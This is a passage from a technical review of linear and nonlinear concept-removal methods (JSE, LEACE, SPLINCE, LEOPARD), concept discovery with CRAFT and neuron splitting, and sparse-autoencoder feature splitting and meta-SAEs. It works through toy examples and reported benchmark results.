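|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| RLACE | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

On Waterbirds, JSE did as well as it had with no correlation in the training data (87.6%). Relative to the uncorrelated case, it lost about 6 percentage points on CelebA and 18 points on MultiNLI, where LEACE did better. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the two MultiNLI concepts overlap in the activations of BERT, the language model they used.

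A further experiment measured over-removal more directly. They trained BERT only on sentence pairs without "!!", so it could not learn to rely on the punctuation. Removing the punctuation concept from this network should therefore not reduce its accuracy. They then estimated the concept on data that contained the correlation and removed it with each method. Only JSE left accuracy unchanged, while the other methods reduced it more as the correlation grew.

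JSE still depends on the two subspaces being perpendicular. When Holstege and colleagues reduced the angle between the two true directions in the simulation from 90 to 75 degrees, JSE removed a small part of the task direction and left a small part of the spurious one. It still beat the other removal methods, but 15 degrees is a mild violation of the assumption. JSE also became less reliable when the sample was small and the correlation strong. Because it needs both labels for every example, the natural comparison is with simpler methods that use the same labels. Holstege and colleagues describe its accuracy as competitive with several methods that reweight the training examples, and they present interpretability as its main purpose.

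JSE and LEACE have different goals, so they aren't entirely comparable. In the two-concept example, JSE leaves c·u, which predicts the background with 75% accuracy. That is acceptable if the aim is to stop a classifier from using the background, but not if the aim is to hide a concept such as a person's gender. No method can make one of two correlated concepts unpredictable while keeping the other fully readable.

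### Preserving the covariance with the task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to reduce the harm while keeping LEACE's guarantee. They called their method SPLICE in the first version of the paper and now call it SPLINCE. Let g_s be the vector of covariances between the activation's coordinates and the unwanted concept, and g_c the same for the task label. SPLINCE looks for a linear map P with two properties:

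P·g_s = 0

P·g_c = g_c

Of the many maps that make the concept linearly unpredictable and keep the activations' covariance with the task exactly as it was, SPLINCE is the one that changes the activations least on average. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* points out that preserving only the length of g_c would be a weaker requirement, because the vector could then change direction and an existing classifier would respond to it differently.

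The resulting map is an oblique projection. An orthogonal projection removes a direction by moving each point along that direction onto the subspace perpendicular to it. An oblique projection moves points along the same direction, but onto a subspace that needn't be perpendicular to it. SPLINCE chooses a subspace that contains g_c, so the projection leaves g_c unchanged.

In the two-concept example, g_s is v + ρu and g_c is u + ρv. To apply P, write the activation as a sum of multiples of these two vectors and drop the multiple of g_s. What remains is

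(c − ρs)/(1 − ρ²) · (u + ρv)

The same quantity, c − ρs, is left after LEACE and after an orthogonal projection of the difference of means. The three methods differ in how they scale it and where they point it:

| Method | Output | Waterbird on water, ρ = 0.9 | Waterbird on land, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (c − ρs)/(1 + ρ²) · (u − ρv) | 0.06 | 1.05 |
| LEACE | (c − ρs) · u | 0.10 | 1.90 |
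| SPLINCE | (c − ρs)/(1 − ρ²) · (u + ρv) | 0.53 | 10.00 |

The last two columns give the component along u, which was 1 for both pictures before removal. SPLINCE has to enlarge the output because the original covariance between activation and bird came partly from the background. Once the background is removed, c − ρs has a covariance of only 1 − ρ² with the bird, and dividing by 1 − ρ² restores the original value. The scaling factor 1/(1 − ρ²) grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 1 the two constraints cannot both hold, because g_s and g_c are the same vector.

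SPLINCE also amplifies noise. If every coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise along u after SPLINCE has a standard deviation of √(1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²). That is 1.5 at ρ = 0.5 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.9, where the signal's standard deviation is only 2.3. The other two projections have the same signal-to-noise ratio in this example, so SPLINCE loses no more information than they do. But its output is much larger and more variable, which matters to any later part of the network that relies on activations of the usual size. SPLINCE is also sensitive to errors in the estimated covariances. At ρ = 0.9 the vectors g_s and g_c are only 6 degrees apart, so a small error in either one changes the projection greatly.

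The benefit appears when the classifier is not retrained after the projection. SPLINCE preserves the covariance between any fixed linear classifier's score and the task label, and reduces the score's covariance with the unwanted concept to zero. Suppose ρ = 0.5 and an existing classifier relies mostly on the background, with weights u + 3v. The orthogonal projection changes its score to −0.4·(c − 0.5s), which has the wrong sign for every bird, while SPLINCE changes it to 3.3·(c − 0.5s), which always has the right sign. LEACE also avoids the reversal in this example, with a score of c − 0.5s.

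Retraining the classifier can cancel this benefit. Two projections that delete the same direction keep the same information in different coordinates, and a linear classifier can adjust its weights to make up for the difference. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that SPLINCE loses its advantage when the classifier is retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). With a penalty, the scale matters, because a larger signal needs smaller weights. The proof suggests that SPLINCE would not have improved on LEACE's result on Waterbirds, at least with an unregularised classifier, since Holstege and colleagues retrained the classifier in that experiment.

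Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters report that SPLINCE outperformed earlier methods on several benchmarks, including Bias in Bios, where the task is to predict a person's occupation from a short biography, and Winobias, which tests whether a model uses gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. On both, SPLINCE removed the unwanted concept, gender, with little damage to the main task. Hiding gender is itself a goal in these fairness tests, so the results don't show that SPLINCE recovers the true direction of a class-relevant concept.

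### What linear removal leaves behind

LEACE and SPLINCE guarantee only that linear classifiers fail. At ρ = 0.5, SPLINCE's output along u in the two-concept example takes four values:

| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Landbird | −2.00 | −0.67 |

Three quarters of the pictures on water show waterbirds, so the average output for water is 0.75 × 0.67 − 0.25 × 2 = 0. The average for land is also 0, so a linear classifier has no difference in averages to use. Yet each output value occurs for only one combination of bird and background. A nonlinear classifier only needs to learn that the background matches the bird when the output is small in magnitude.

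Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, cite earlier evidence that nonlinear classifiers can recover concepts from real text representations after linear erasure. Their method, LEOPARD, tries to make the entire distribution of activations the same with and without the concept, whereas LEACE equalises only the averages. It learns an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between the two distributions by comparing the similarity of examples within each group with the similarity across groups. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

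LEOPARD had difficulty removing strong linear signals on its own, so Saillenfest and Lemberger first applied an orthogonal version of LEACE and then ran LEOPARD on what was left. For the same resistance to nonlinear classifiers, the combination kept more dimensions than LEOPARD alone.

On Bias in Bios, erasing gender also made occupation much harder to predict. Before erasure, nonlinear classifiers predicted gender from BERT's activations with 99.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 53.5%, and occupation with 80.0%. With 150 dimensions left after the two stages, accuracy was 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for occupation. With 50 dimensions left, both were 54.1%. Of two earlier methods that use nonlinear maps, FaRM left gender at 58.8% and occupation at 55.6%, and KRaM left them at 56.4% and 51.4%.

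Erasure damaged the task much less on DIAL, a set of tweets labeled for dialect and sentiment. KRaM reduced dialect accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a version of DIAL in which dialect and sentiment are balanced. In Bias in Bios, by contrast, some occupations have many more women than others, so part of the information about occupation is also information about gender. The datasets and networks differ in other ways too, but we would expect a gap like this if correlation forces an eraser to damage the task. In the two-concept example, the only orthogonal projection that makes the two backgrounds indistinguishable deletes both u and v.

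Whether nonlinear traces of a concept matter depends on the layer where the concept is removed. Holstege and colleagues note that a linear last layer can't use these traces for a yes/no decision, so linear removal just before that layer is enough to keep the concept out of the prediction. If the concept is removed earlier, the nonlinear layers that follow can rebuild it from what is left.

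## Splitting a concept again at an earlier layer

The projection methods need labels for the spurious concept and work on the activations of a single layer. CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization; Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) instead finds concepts in unlabelled image crops, and when a concept is hard to interpret, the user splits it at an earlier layer. Related methods factorise groups of neurons in language models or learn a whole hierarchy inside one dictionary, whereas CRAFT gets its finer level from another layer.

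### How CRAFT finds concepts

To explain a class such as "chain saw", Fel and colleagues collect the images the network assigns to it, including misclassified ones, since these may reveal biases. They take random crops of the images, resize them, run them through the network and record the activations at one layer. A convolutional layer has separate activations for each location in the crop, so they average over the locations. This gives a table A with one row per crop.

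The next step is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates A by the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W

NMF finds non-negative matrices U and W that minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖². Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the strength of every concept in one crop. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts. The activations in A must also be non-negative, as they are in a layer that ends in ReLU. Because U and W have no negative entries, concepts can only add to an activation and can't cancel each other. For a new image, the user keeps W fixed and solves only for the concept strengths.

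For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Several of these aren't defining features of a chain saw. When a network classified an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel", CRAFT traced the mistake mainly to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", the latter typical of people who shovel snow. CRAFT can therefore reveal a spurious concept that nobody has labeled, which ICON can't do.

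However, the factorisation may not be unique. Suppose that regions showing a bird have the activation u = (1, 0) and regions showing water have v = (0, 1). If the bird fills a fraction φ of a crop and water fills the rest, the averaged activation is

φu + (1 − φ)v

If some crops show only the bird and others only water, an exact factorisation into two concepts has to return u and v. But if the bird fills between one third and two thirds of every crop, the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) also reconstruct every activation exactly. Each of these directions mixes the two concepts, and the cosine between them is 0.8. The NMF objective does not favour u and v over this mixed pair.

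Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF can have several solutions and report that their results varied little between runs. But an algorithm can return the same mixed directions every time, so stability doesn't show that the directions are right.

### The second factorisation

The concepts that CRAFT finds depend on which layer it factorises. Fel and colleagues argue that late layers merge the concepts of a class because a classifier has to make its classes linearly separable by the last layer. Training therefore moves the activations of images from the same class closer together, an effect known as neural collapse. This shrinks the differences between the class's concepts, so factorising a late layer may return a cluster of crops that makes no sense to a person.

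Their remedy has three steps:

1. Factorise the crops' activations at a late layer and pick a concept that is hard to interpret.
2. Select the 10% of crops with the highest strength for that concept.
3. Compute the activations of these crops at an earlier layer and factorise them to get sub-concepts.

The user can repeat the procedure on any sub-concept that is still unclear. Selecting the images of a class and factorising them at an earlier layer is the same procedure, with the class as the concept to split.

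The 10% rule selects crops that are more alike, which can make correlated concepts harder to separate. Suppose a late layer has merged bird and water into one concept that is strongest when both are present. If at least 10% of the crops show both, the rule may select only those crops. Even if the earlier layer has separate directions for bird and water, the second factorisation can then separate them only if their proportions vary enough across the selected crops. Factorising all the crops at the earlier layer would keep those that show only a bird or only water.

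### Scoring a concept's importance

A concept that makes sense to a person may have no effect on the network's output. To measure the effect, Fel and colleagues multiply each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activation from the altered strengths, and run it through the rest of the network. They repeat this many times and calculate the total Sobol index, a measure from the field of sensitivity analysis. For concept i it is

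Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here Y is the network's output and Mᵢ is the multiplier for concept i. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers are fixed. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the first concept scores 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the concepts matter only in combination, as in Y = M₁M₂, each scores 4/7. These scores add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

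Fel and colleagues tested the importance scores by removing concepts in order of importance and measuring how fast the network's score for the class fell. Across 100,000 images, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the ranking from TCAV, an older gradient-based method.

The multipliers are independent, so the index can assign different importance to two concepts that always occur together in the data. But it only scores the directions NMF found, so if one of them mixes bird and water, its score applies to the mixture.

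### Human tests of the recursion

Fel and colleagues tested the second factorisation on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. In the intruder test, participants looked at five crops from the same class, four of which expressed the same concept, and picked the odd one out. Each participant did this 15 times with concepts and 15 times with sub-concepts. In the other test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose whether it fitted better with the concept's crops or the sub-concept's.

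| | Experts | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, original concepts | 70.19% | 61.08% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 74.81% (p = 0.18) | 67.03% (p = 0.043) |
| Preferred the sub-concept | 76.1% (p < 0.001) | 74.95% (p < 0.001) |

Participants would find the intruder 20% of the time by guessing, so the original concepts were already fairly coherent. The improvement from recursion was less than one extra correct answer per person in 15 attempts, and among the experts it could easily be due to chance. The preference for sub-concepts was much clearer, but a narrower group of crops will tend to look more similar to any crop taken from it. Splitting the same crops again at the original layer might have produced a similar preference. Without that comparison, the tests can't show how much the earlier layer contributed.

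Neither test measures whether a sub-concept is separate from a correlated one. Suppose CRAFT splits "waterbird on water" into "gull over the sea" and "duck on a pond". Both groups are more coherent than the original, and people would probably prefer them and spot an intruder more easily. But bird and water are as entangled as before. A direct test would remove a sub-concept for water and measure the network's accuracy on waterbirds on land.

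### The husky and fox tasks

A separate experiment tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's output, but it did not test the recursion. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output on new images without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy over three sessions, divided by the average accuracy of people who trained without explanations.

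On a husky-or-wolf task with a biased classifier, CRAFT scored 1.53. Participants averaged 94% accuracy with CRAFT, compared with 62% without explanations. The best heatmap method, which highlights the pixels that influenced a prediction, scored 1.34. CRAFT scored 1.38 without its heatmaps, which locate each concept in the image, so most of its benefit came from the concepts. On a leaf classification task, CRAFT scored 1.15.

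CRAFT failed on the third task, in which participants had to predict whether a network would label an image "red fox" or "kit fox". Its score was 0.87, meaning that people did worse with the explanations than without them. None of the other methods beat the baseline either.

The husky result is good evidence that CRAFT can help people notice a network's bias. Noticing a bias requires a less clean separation of concepts than removing it, because a concept direction that contains part of the animal can still produce crops that make the role of the background obvious.

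### Splitting neurons by their inputs

Another group of methods also uses an earlier layer, but to split single neurons. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) start from neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as hairy dogs and mazes. They assume that each of these features reaches the neuron through different units in the layer below.

For each of the 100 images that activate a neuron most, they calculate how much every lower unit i contributed:

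Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Aₖ is the neuron's activation and Aᵢ is the lower unit's. The derivative measures how much Aₖ changes when Aᵢ changes slightly. The method then groups the images by their contributions using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and treats each group as a "virtual" neuron, without changing the network. A new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose typical contributions are closest to its own.

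Dreyer and colleagues compared PURE with clustering the images by their activations in the neuron's own layer. They used CLIP, a separate image model, to measure how similar the images within each group were, and PURE produced the more coherent groups. They suggest that activations reflect everything in an image, whereas contributions reflect only what drives the neuron. For example, when they clustered images by activations for a neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon, unrelated objects such as aeroplanes and boats affected the groups. The study had no human participants, and they list human feedback as future work.

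PURE usefully ignores a background that doesn't drive the neuron, but it is less suited to one that does. Suppose a neuron adds its inputs from a "dog" unit and a "maze" unit. An image of a dog has the contributions (1, 0), an image of a maze has (0, 1), and clustering separates them. If the two units respond to birds and water instead, the images that activate the neuron most show both, so their contributions are all near (1, 1) and they form a single cluster. PURE can separate alternative causes of a neuron's activity, but correlated concepts tend to be present together. NMF is better suited to the problem in this respect because it can describe a crop as a sum of several concepts.

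Later methods turn the groups into real units. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) splits one mixed channel into several, each active for a single concept. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) note that this approach needs labels, which their method, *DUNE*, does not. DUNE clusters contributions much as PURE does, but for single image locations instead of whole images, so it may be able to separate a bird from the water beside it. It then divides each of the neuron's incoming weights among new subunits, so that the subunits' weights, and therefore their activations, add up exactly to the originals.

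Bağcı and colleagues also tested removal. In a model that writes image captions, they found the subunits that contributed most to a "yes" when the model was asked whether an image contained, for example, a cake, and suppressed them. At several levels of success in removing the target from captions, DUNE kept more of the other concepts than interventions on the original neurons or on four types of SAE. This is closer to the test that CRAFT lacks. But the retention score covers all the other concepts together, so it doesn't show what happens to those that usually accompany the target, such as the plate under the cake.

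### Last-layer retraining and the evidence on merging

The success of Deep Feature Reweighting, in which Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only the last layer on balanced data, is evidence that late layers don't completely merge the concepts of a class. If they did, no classifier on the last layer could separate those concepts.

They used Dominoes images to test how much information remains in the last activations. Each image has a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture, which determines the class, in the bottom half. In one version, the digits came from MNIST and the harder pictures were photographs of cars and trucks from CIFAR-10. When digit and class matched in 95% or 99% of the training images, the retrained classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained without the digits.

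When the two halves always matched in training, the original networks misclassified every image in at least one mismatched combination. Retraining still gave high accuracy when the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. With cars and trucks, the network may never have learned the harder concept well, so merging may not have caused the failure.

### Average pooling as a source of mixing

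Chew and Wang argue that much of the mixing enters after the last convolutional layer, when the network averages over locations (global average pooling). Their images of photographs joined to digits are a ten-class version of Dominoes, and they call the photograph's share of the total effect the Core Effect Percentage (CEP):

CEP = average of E_core / (E_core + E_spu) × 100%

E_core is the effect of swapping the photograph, and E_spu that of swapping the digit. If a new photograph changes the output by 3 and a new digit changes it by 1, the CEP for that image is 75%. The CEP of a network's predictions depended on how they trained it:

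| Training | CEP |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on correlated data | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.6% |
| Last-layer retraining with an extra layer | 83.0% |
| Retraining the last layer and the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Deep Attention Reweighting | 95.2% |
| Ordinary training without the correlation | 95.6% |

Chew and Wang's Deep Attention Reweighting calculates a weight for each location from the image's activations, so the emphasis can follow an object wherever it appears. They trained this weighting and a new last layer on 1,000 balanced images and left the rest of the network unchanged. When they trained the same components to recognise the digit instead, the CEP fell to 6.1%. The grid of activations therefore still contained both concepts in a form the weighting could separate.

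A linear classifier may still be able to separate the photograph from the digit when averaged channels mix the two. If one channel equals c + s and another c − s, both depend equally on the two concepts, but their sum, 2c, depends on only one. The retrained classifiers could have used such combinations but still relied on the digit, which is stronger evidence than the mixing.

The gains in accuracy were smaller than the gains in CEP. The next table gives accuracy on images where the spurious correlation doesn't hold. Spawrious and Spuco-Animals pair animals with backgrounds, and UrbanCars pairs cars with backgrounds and nearby objects.

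| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Deep Attention Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

On Waterbirds, weighting locations added only 1.3 percentage points to last-layer retraining. Chew and Wang started their Waterbirds networks from random weights, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues started theirs from weights trained on ImageNet, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. Weighting locations also can't improve a network that has learned the class-relevant concept poorly.

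### Implications for CRAFT

CRAFT also averages over locations within each crop. This does little harm when a crop shows only one object. When a crop shows both a bird and water, the average combines them before NMF begins, even if the layer represented them separately at different locations. CRAFT applies the same average at the earlier layer, so recursion alone doesn't remove this source of mixing.

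If pooling is the main cause, smaller crops should help more than an earlier layer, because more of them would show only the bird or only the water. Another option is to give every location its own row in A. Fel and colleagues argue that an older method that works on single locations treats grass at the top and bottom of an image as different concepts. Rows that don't record position should reduce this problem. Fel and colleagues did not vary the pooling in their tests of recursion, so its effect on CRAFT's concepts is unknown.

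Using finer locations can't separate concepts that occupy the same place. When Chew and Wang coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the class, their weighting did no better than last-layer retraining. An earlier layer might still help in this case if it encodes colour and shape along different directions.

But early layers may not yet represent the class-relevant concept in a usable form. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) extends last-layer retraining to features from all layers, and the resulting classifier used mostly features from deeper layers. This suggests that, for CRAFT, a layer shortly before the concepts merge is a better choice than one near the input.

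## Decomposing learned features a second time

CRAFT finds its sub-concepts by going back to an earlier layer. Another kind of recursion decomposes the dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) within a single layer. This can separate concepts only if the latents of a large dictionary are combinations of simpler parts.

### Feature splitting

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary often causes feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a code that writes binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 text that encodes ASCII characters.

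Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs approach a canonical list of features as they grow, and concluded that they don't. They call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break into smaller parts). If enlarging a dictionary only split its features into finer ones, researchers could keep enlarging it until nothing split any more, and they would then have a full list of the network's features.

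### Comparing dictionaries by stitching

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. To compare two SAEs, they added a latent from the larger one to the smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. They call it a novel latent if the error falls, which means it carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and a reconstruction latent if the error rises, which means the combined dictionary contains the same information twice.

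Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they compare the latents' directions instead. A latent counts as novel if its cosine with every direction in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. For SAEs trained on another model, Gemma 2 2B, the best threshold was 0.4. A reconstruction latent can be added only if its counterparts are removed, so they link all pairs of latents whose cosine is above the threshold and swap each linked group as a whole.

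Small dictionaries are incomplete, since adding the novel latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one cut the reconstruction error by almost 10%. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest direction in the smaller dictionary has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Differences between training runs don't explain most of the novel latents, because 94% of latents had a match when both SAEs were the same size.

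Some narrow latents in the linked groups resembled several broad latents in the smaller dictionary, as if the larger SAE had combined them. If broad latents had simply split, each narrow latent should have resembled only one.

### The blue square

The training loss can reward such combinations. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE with six latents can have one for each direction, and a blue square then activates the "blue" and "square" latents, both at strength 1.

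An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination of colour and shape. Its "blue square" latent has direction (blue + square)/√2 and rebuilds the same activation on its own at strength √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the mixed one is sparser, as it was for bird and background, and the sum of activations that the loss penalises falls from 2 to 1.41. This happens even if colour and shape are independent, so a larger dictionary can mix concepts that a smaller one kept separate.

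### Meta-SAEs

A second SAE can undo this mixing if its dictionary is small enough. Given the nine combination directions as data and only six latents, it can rebuild all nine exactly by learning the colours and shapes and adding one colour to one shape for each direction. With nine latents, it could copy its data by assigning one latent to each direction. Leask and colleagues call the second network a meta-SAE and its units meta-latents.

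They trained one on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents, about one for every 21 directions, and used four of them per direction on average. For a latent that responds to the Android operating system, the meta-latents were:

- mobile phones
- operating systems
- Californian cities

The first two help define Android. The third, the Californian part, probably reflects how often Android is mentioned near the home of the technology industry. Someone might want to remove this kind of associated concept. However, we can't tell from the decomposition whether GPT-2 uses the association or the first SAE mixed it in, and Leask and colleagues did not test the effect of removing the Californian part.

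In a bulk check of the decompositions, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The four wrong options came from random latents, so a rough topical match was enough. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance of the latents' directions. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E, but a large part of its direction may be specific to Einstein.

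The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. The second decomposition therefore finds few directions that a small SAE would have missed, but it does show which simple directions each complex latent combines.

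### The case against a correct dictionary size

Leask and colleagues argue that no dictionary size gives a list of features that is both complete and atomic, because small dictionaries lack features and large ones contain latents that break down into parts. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

Larger dictionaries were not better for removing concepts. One test involved ablating the latents most relevant to one class and checking whether linear classifiers for the other classes kept their accuracy. The score for isolating a single class tended to fall as the dictionary grew, though not with every increase in size.

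The argument is about SAEs and leaves open whether the network itself has canonical features. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Their eight GPT-2 SAEs had nearly the same sparsity, between 35 and 44 active latents per input, although the largest was 128 times the size of the smallest.

### Penalising directions that are easy to rebuild

A meta-SAE can also influence the first SAE while it trains. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the two together and penalises the first, or primary, SAE for directions that the meta-SAE rebuilds easily. If d is a dictionary direction and d̂ its reconstruction, the penalty for that direction is

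p = exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

The primary SAE minimises its usual loss plus λ₂ times the average of p over all its directions. With σ² = 1 and directions of length 1, p is 1 if the meta-SAE reconstructs a direction perfectly and 0.37 if it outputs zero. Training alternates between ten steps for the primary SAE, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps that train the meta-SAE on the new directions.

In the coloured-shapes example, this penalty counteracts the reward for "blue square", since a small meta-dictionary of colours and shapes rebuilds that direction easily. Levinson tried it on GPT-2 Large with 20,480 primary latents and 1,800 meta-latents. He measured how often pairs of latents fire together with the coefficient φ, the correlation between two on/off variables. He also had a language model describe each latent and a judge model use the description to tell real examples from altered ones,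 with a score of 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. The best setting, λ₂ = 0.3 and σ² = 1, gave these results:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute φ | 0.00227 | 0.00210 |
| Description score | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.097 | 9.3% higher |
| Increase in GPT-2's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation | 2.5% | 3.1% |

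The gains are small. Co-occurrence fell by 7.5% relative to the ordinary SAE in the table, but by only about 2% relative to the average of four other ordinary SAEs (0.00215). The description score improved for 51.6% of matched latents. With a stronger penalty (λ₂ = 1), co-occurrence was higher than in the ordinary SAE at every setting of σ². Levinson suggests that a strong penalty separates directions that should share a part.

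Individual latents did split in sensible ways. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the jointly trained one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". In a preliminary run on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" split into one for the food and one for the files that websites store. These splits separate alternative meanings of a word, and a sentence normally uses only one of them. Separating a bird from its background is a different problem because both appear in the same picture.

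Low co-occurrence is also a questionable goal for correlated concepts, because correct latents for two concepts that occur together must fire together. In the earlier example, bird and background match in 75% of pictures. Separate latents for waterbird, landbird, water and land have an average absolute φ of 0.67. Four latents for the combinations, such as "waterbird on water", have an average of 0.32, so they score better even though each one mixes bird and background.

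### Splitting as a property of the network

The blue square suggests that SAE training creates the mixtures. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) argues that splitting may instead reflect how the network combines its neurons. The paper studies the MLP layers of language models, where each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's internal state.

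Their method resembles the factorisation in CRAFT, but its features can have negative entries because neurons in these models often have negative activations. Each feature keeps only its largest entries, usually the top 1%, so it corresponds to a small group of neurons.

They apply the method recursively by factorising the features themselves, reducing their number from 400 to 200, then 100, then 50. This recursion goes from narrow concepts to broad ones, the reverse of CRAFT's. On 200 sentences about time, features for single days merged into broader ones for parts of the week and then for days in general.

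They then intervened on the neurons in GPT-2 Large. Amplifying the neurons that all seven day features shared raised the next-word scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons unique to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the scores of most other days. The network thus seems to build "Tuesday" from a general part and a specific part, and to use both. If so, a larger SAE that replaces a "day" latent with seven narrower ones would reflect real structure.

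A broader test gave weaker support. Shafran and colleagues took the words that each narrow feature promoted most and checked whether the broad feature above it promoted them too. It did for 46% of these words in Llama 3.1 8B and 37% in Gemma 2 2B, against 5% and 0% for unrelated features. But the second factorisation builds the broad features from what the narrow ones have in common, so their effects will inevitably overlap somewhat. Shafran and colleagues also never used more than 500 features, far fewer than a typical SAE has.

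This account is compatible with meta-SAEs, because the network can form a "Tuesday" direction by adding simpler directions. The weekday intervention is better evidence that such parts matter, because it changes the network's output, whereas Leask and colleagues judged their parts by descriptions and reconstruction.

### Atoms and molecules

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that Leask and colleagues doubted. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a long fixed list, and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough for the sum to determine which atoms it contains. Under these assumptions, they prove that an SAE with the right number of active latents recovers the most common atoms, and recovers more of them as its dictionary grows. An atom is guaranteed to be recovered if it occurs more often than a fixed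 multiple of the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary.

Smaller SAEs also learn mixtures, which they call molecules. Suppose every text about a cat activates the atoms "pet" and "cat", and every text about a dog activates "pet" and "dog", all at strength 1. What an SAE learns depends on how many latents it can spend on these texts:

| Latents | Directions | Fires on all pets? |
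|---|---|---|
| One | 2·pet + cat + dog | Yes |
| Two | pet + cat; pet + dog | None does |
| Three | pet; cat; dog | "Pet" does |

An SAE with two latents splits the broad latent. With three, the broad latent returns, but only if the SAE may use two latents per text. If it may use only one, the two molecules remain the best solution however large the dictionary is. Training likewise favors combining any two atoms that often occur together, because a single direction for both uses one fewer dictionary entry and one fewer active latent.

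Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested the theory's three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many latents of a small SAE persist in every larger one | 73% of directions in one model's 4,096-latent SAE and 69% in the other's had a match in all five larger SAEs |
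| SAEs trained on different data share latents | 26% to 59% of directions matched, against at most 15% for principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance |
| Large enough SAEs have latents for both parents and children | Average recovery of word prefixes, places and species was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents |

The third prediction is the most surprising, because it implies that a broad latent lost to splitting should return, as happened with words beginning with "a". With 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the words for each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24% of the "ab" words, and a separate "ab" latent pointed along a mixture of 0.85 "ab" and 0.36 "a". With 131,072 latents, the "a" latent fired on at least 93% of the words for each prefix.

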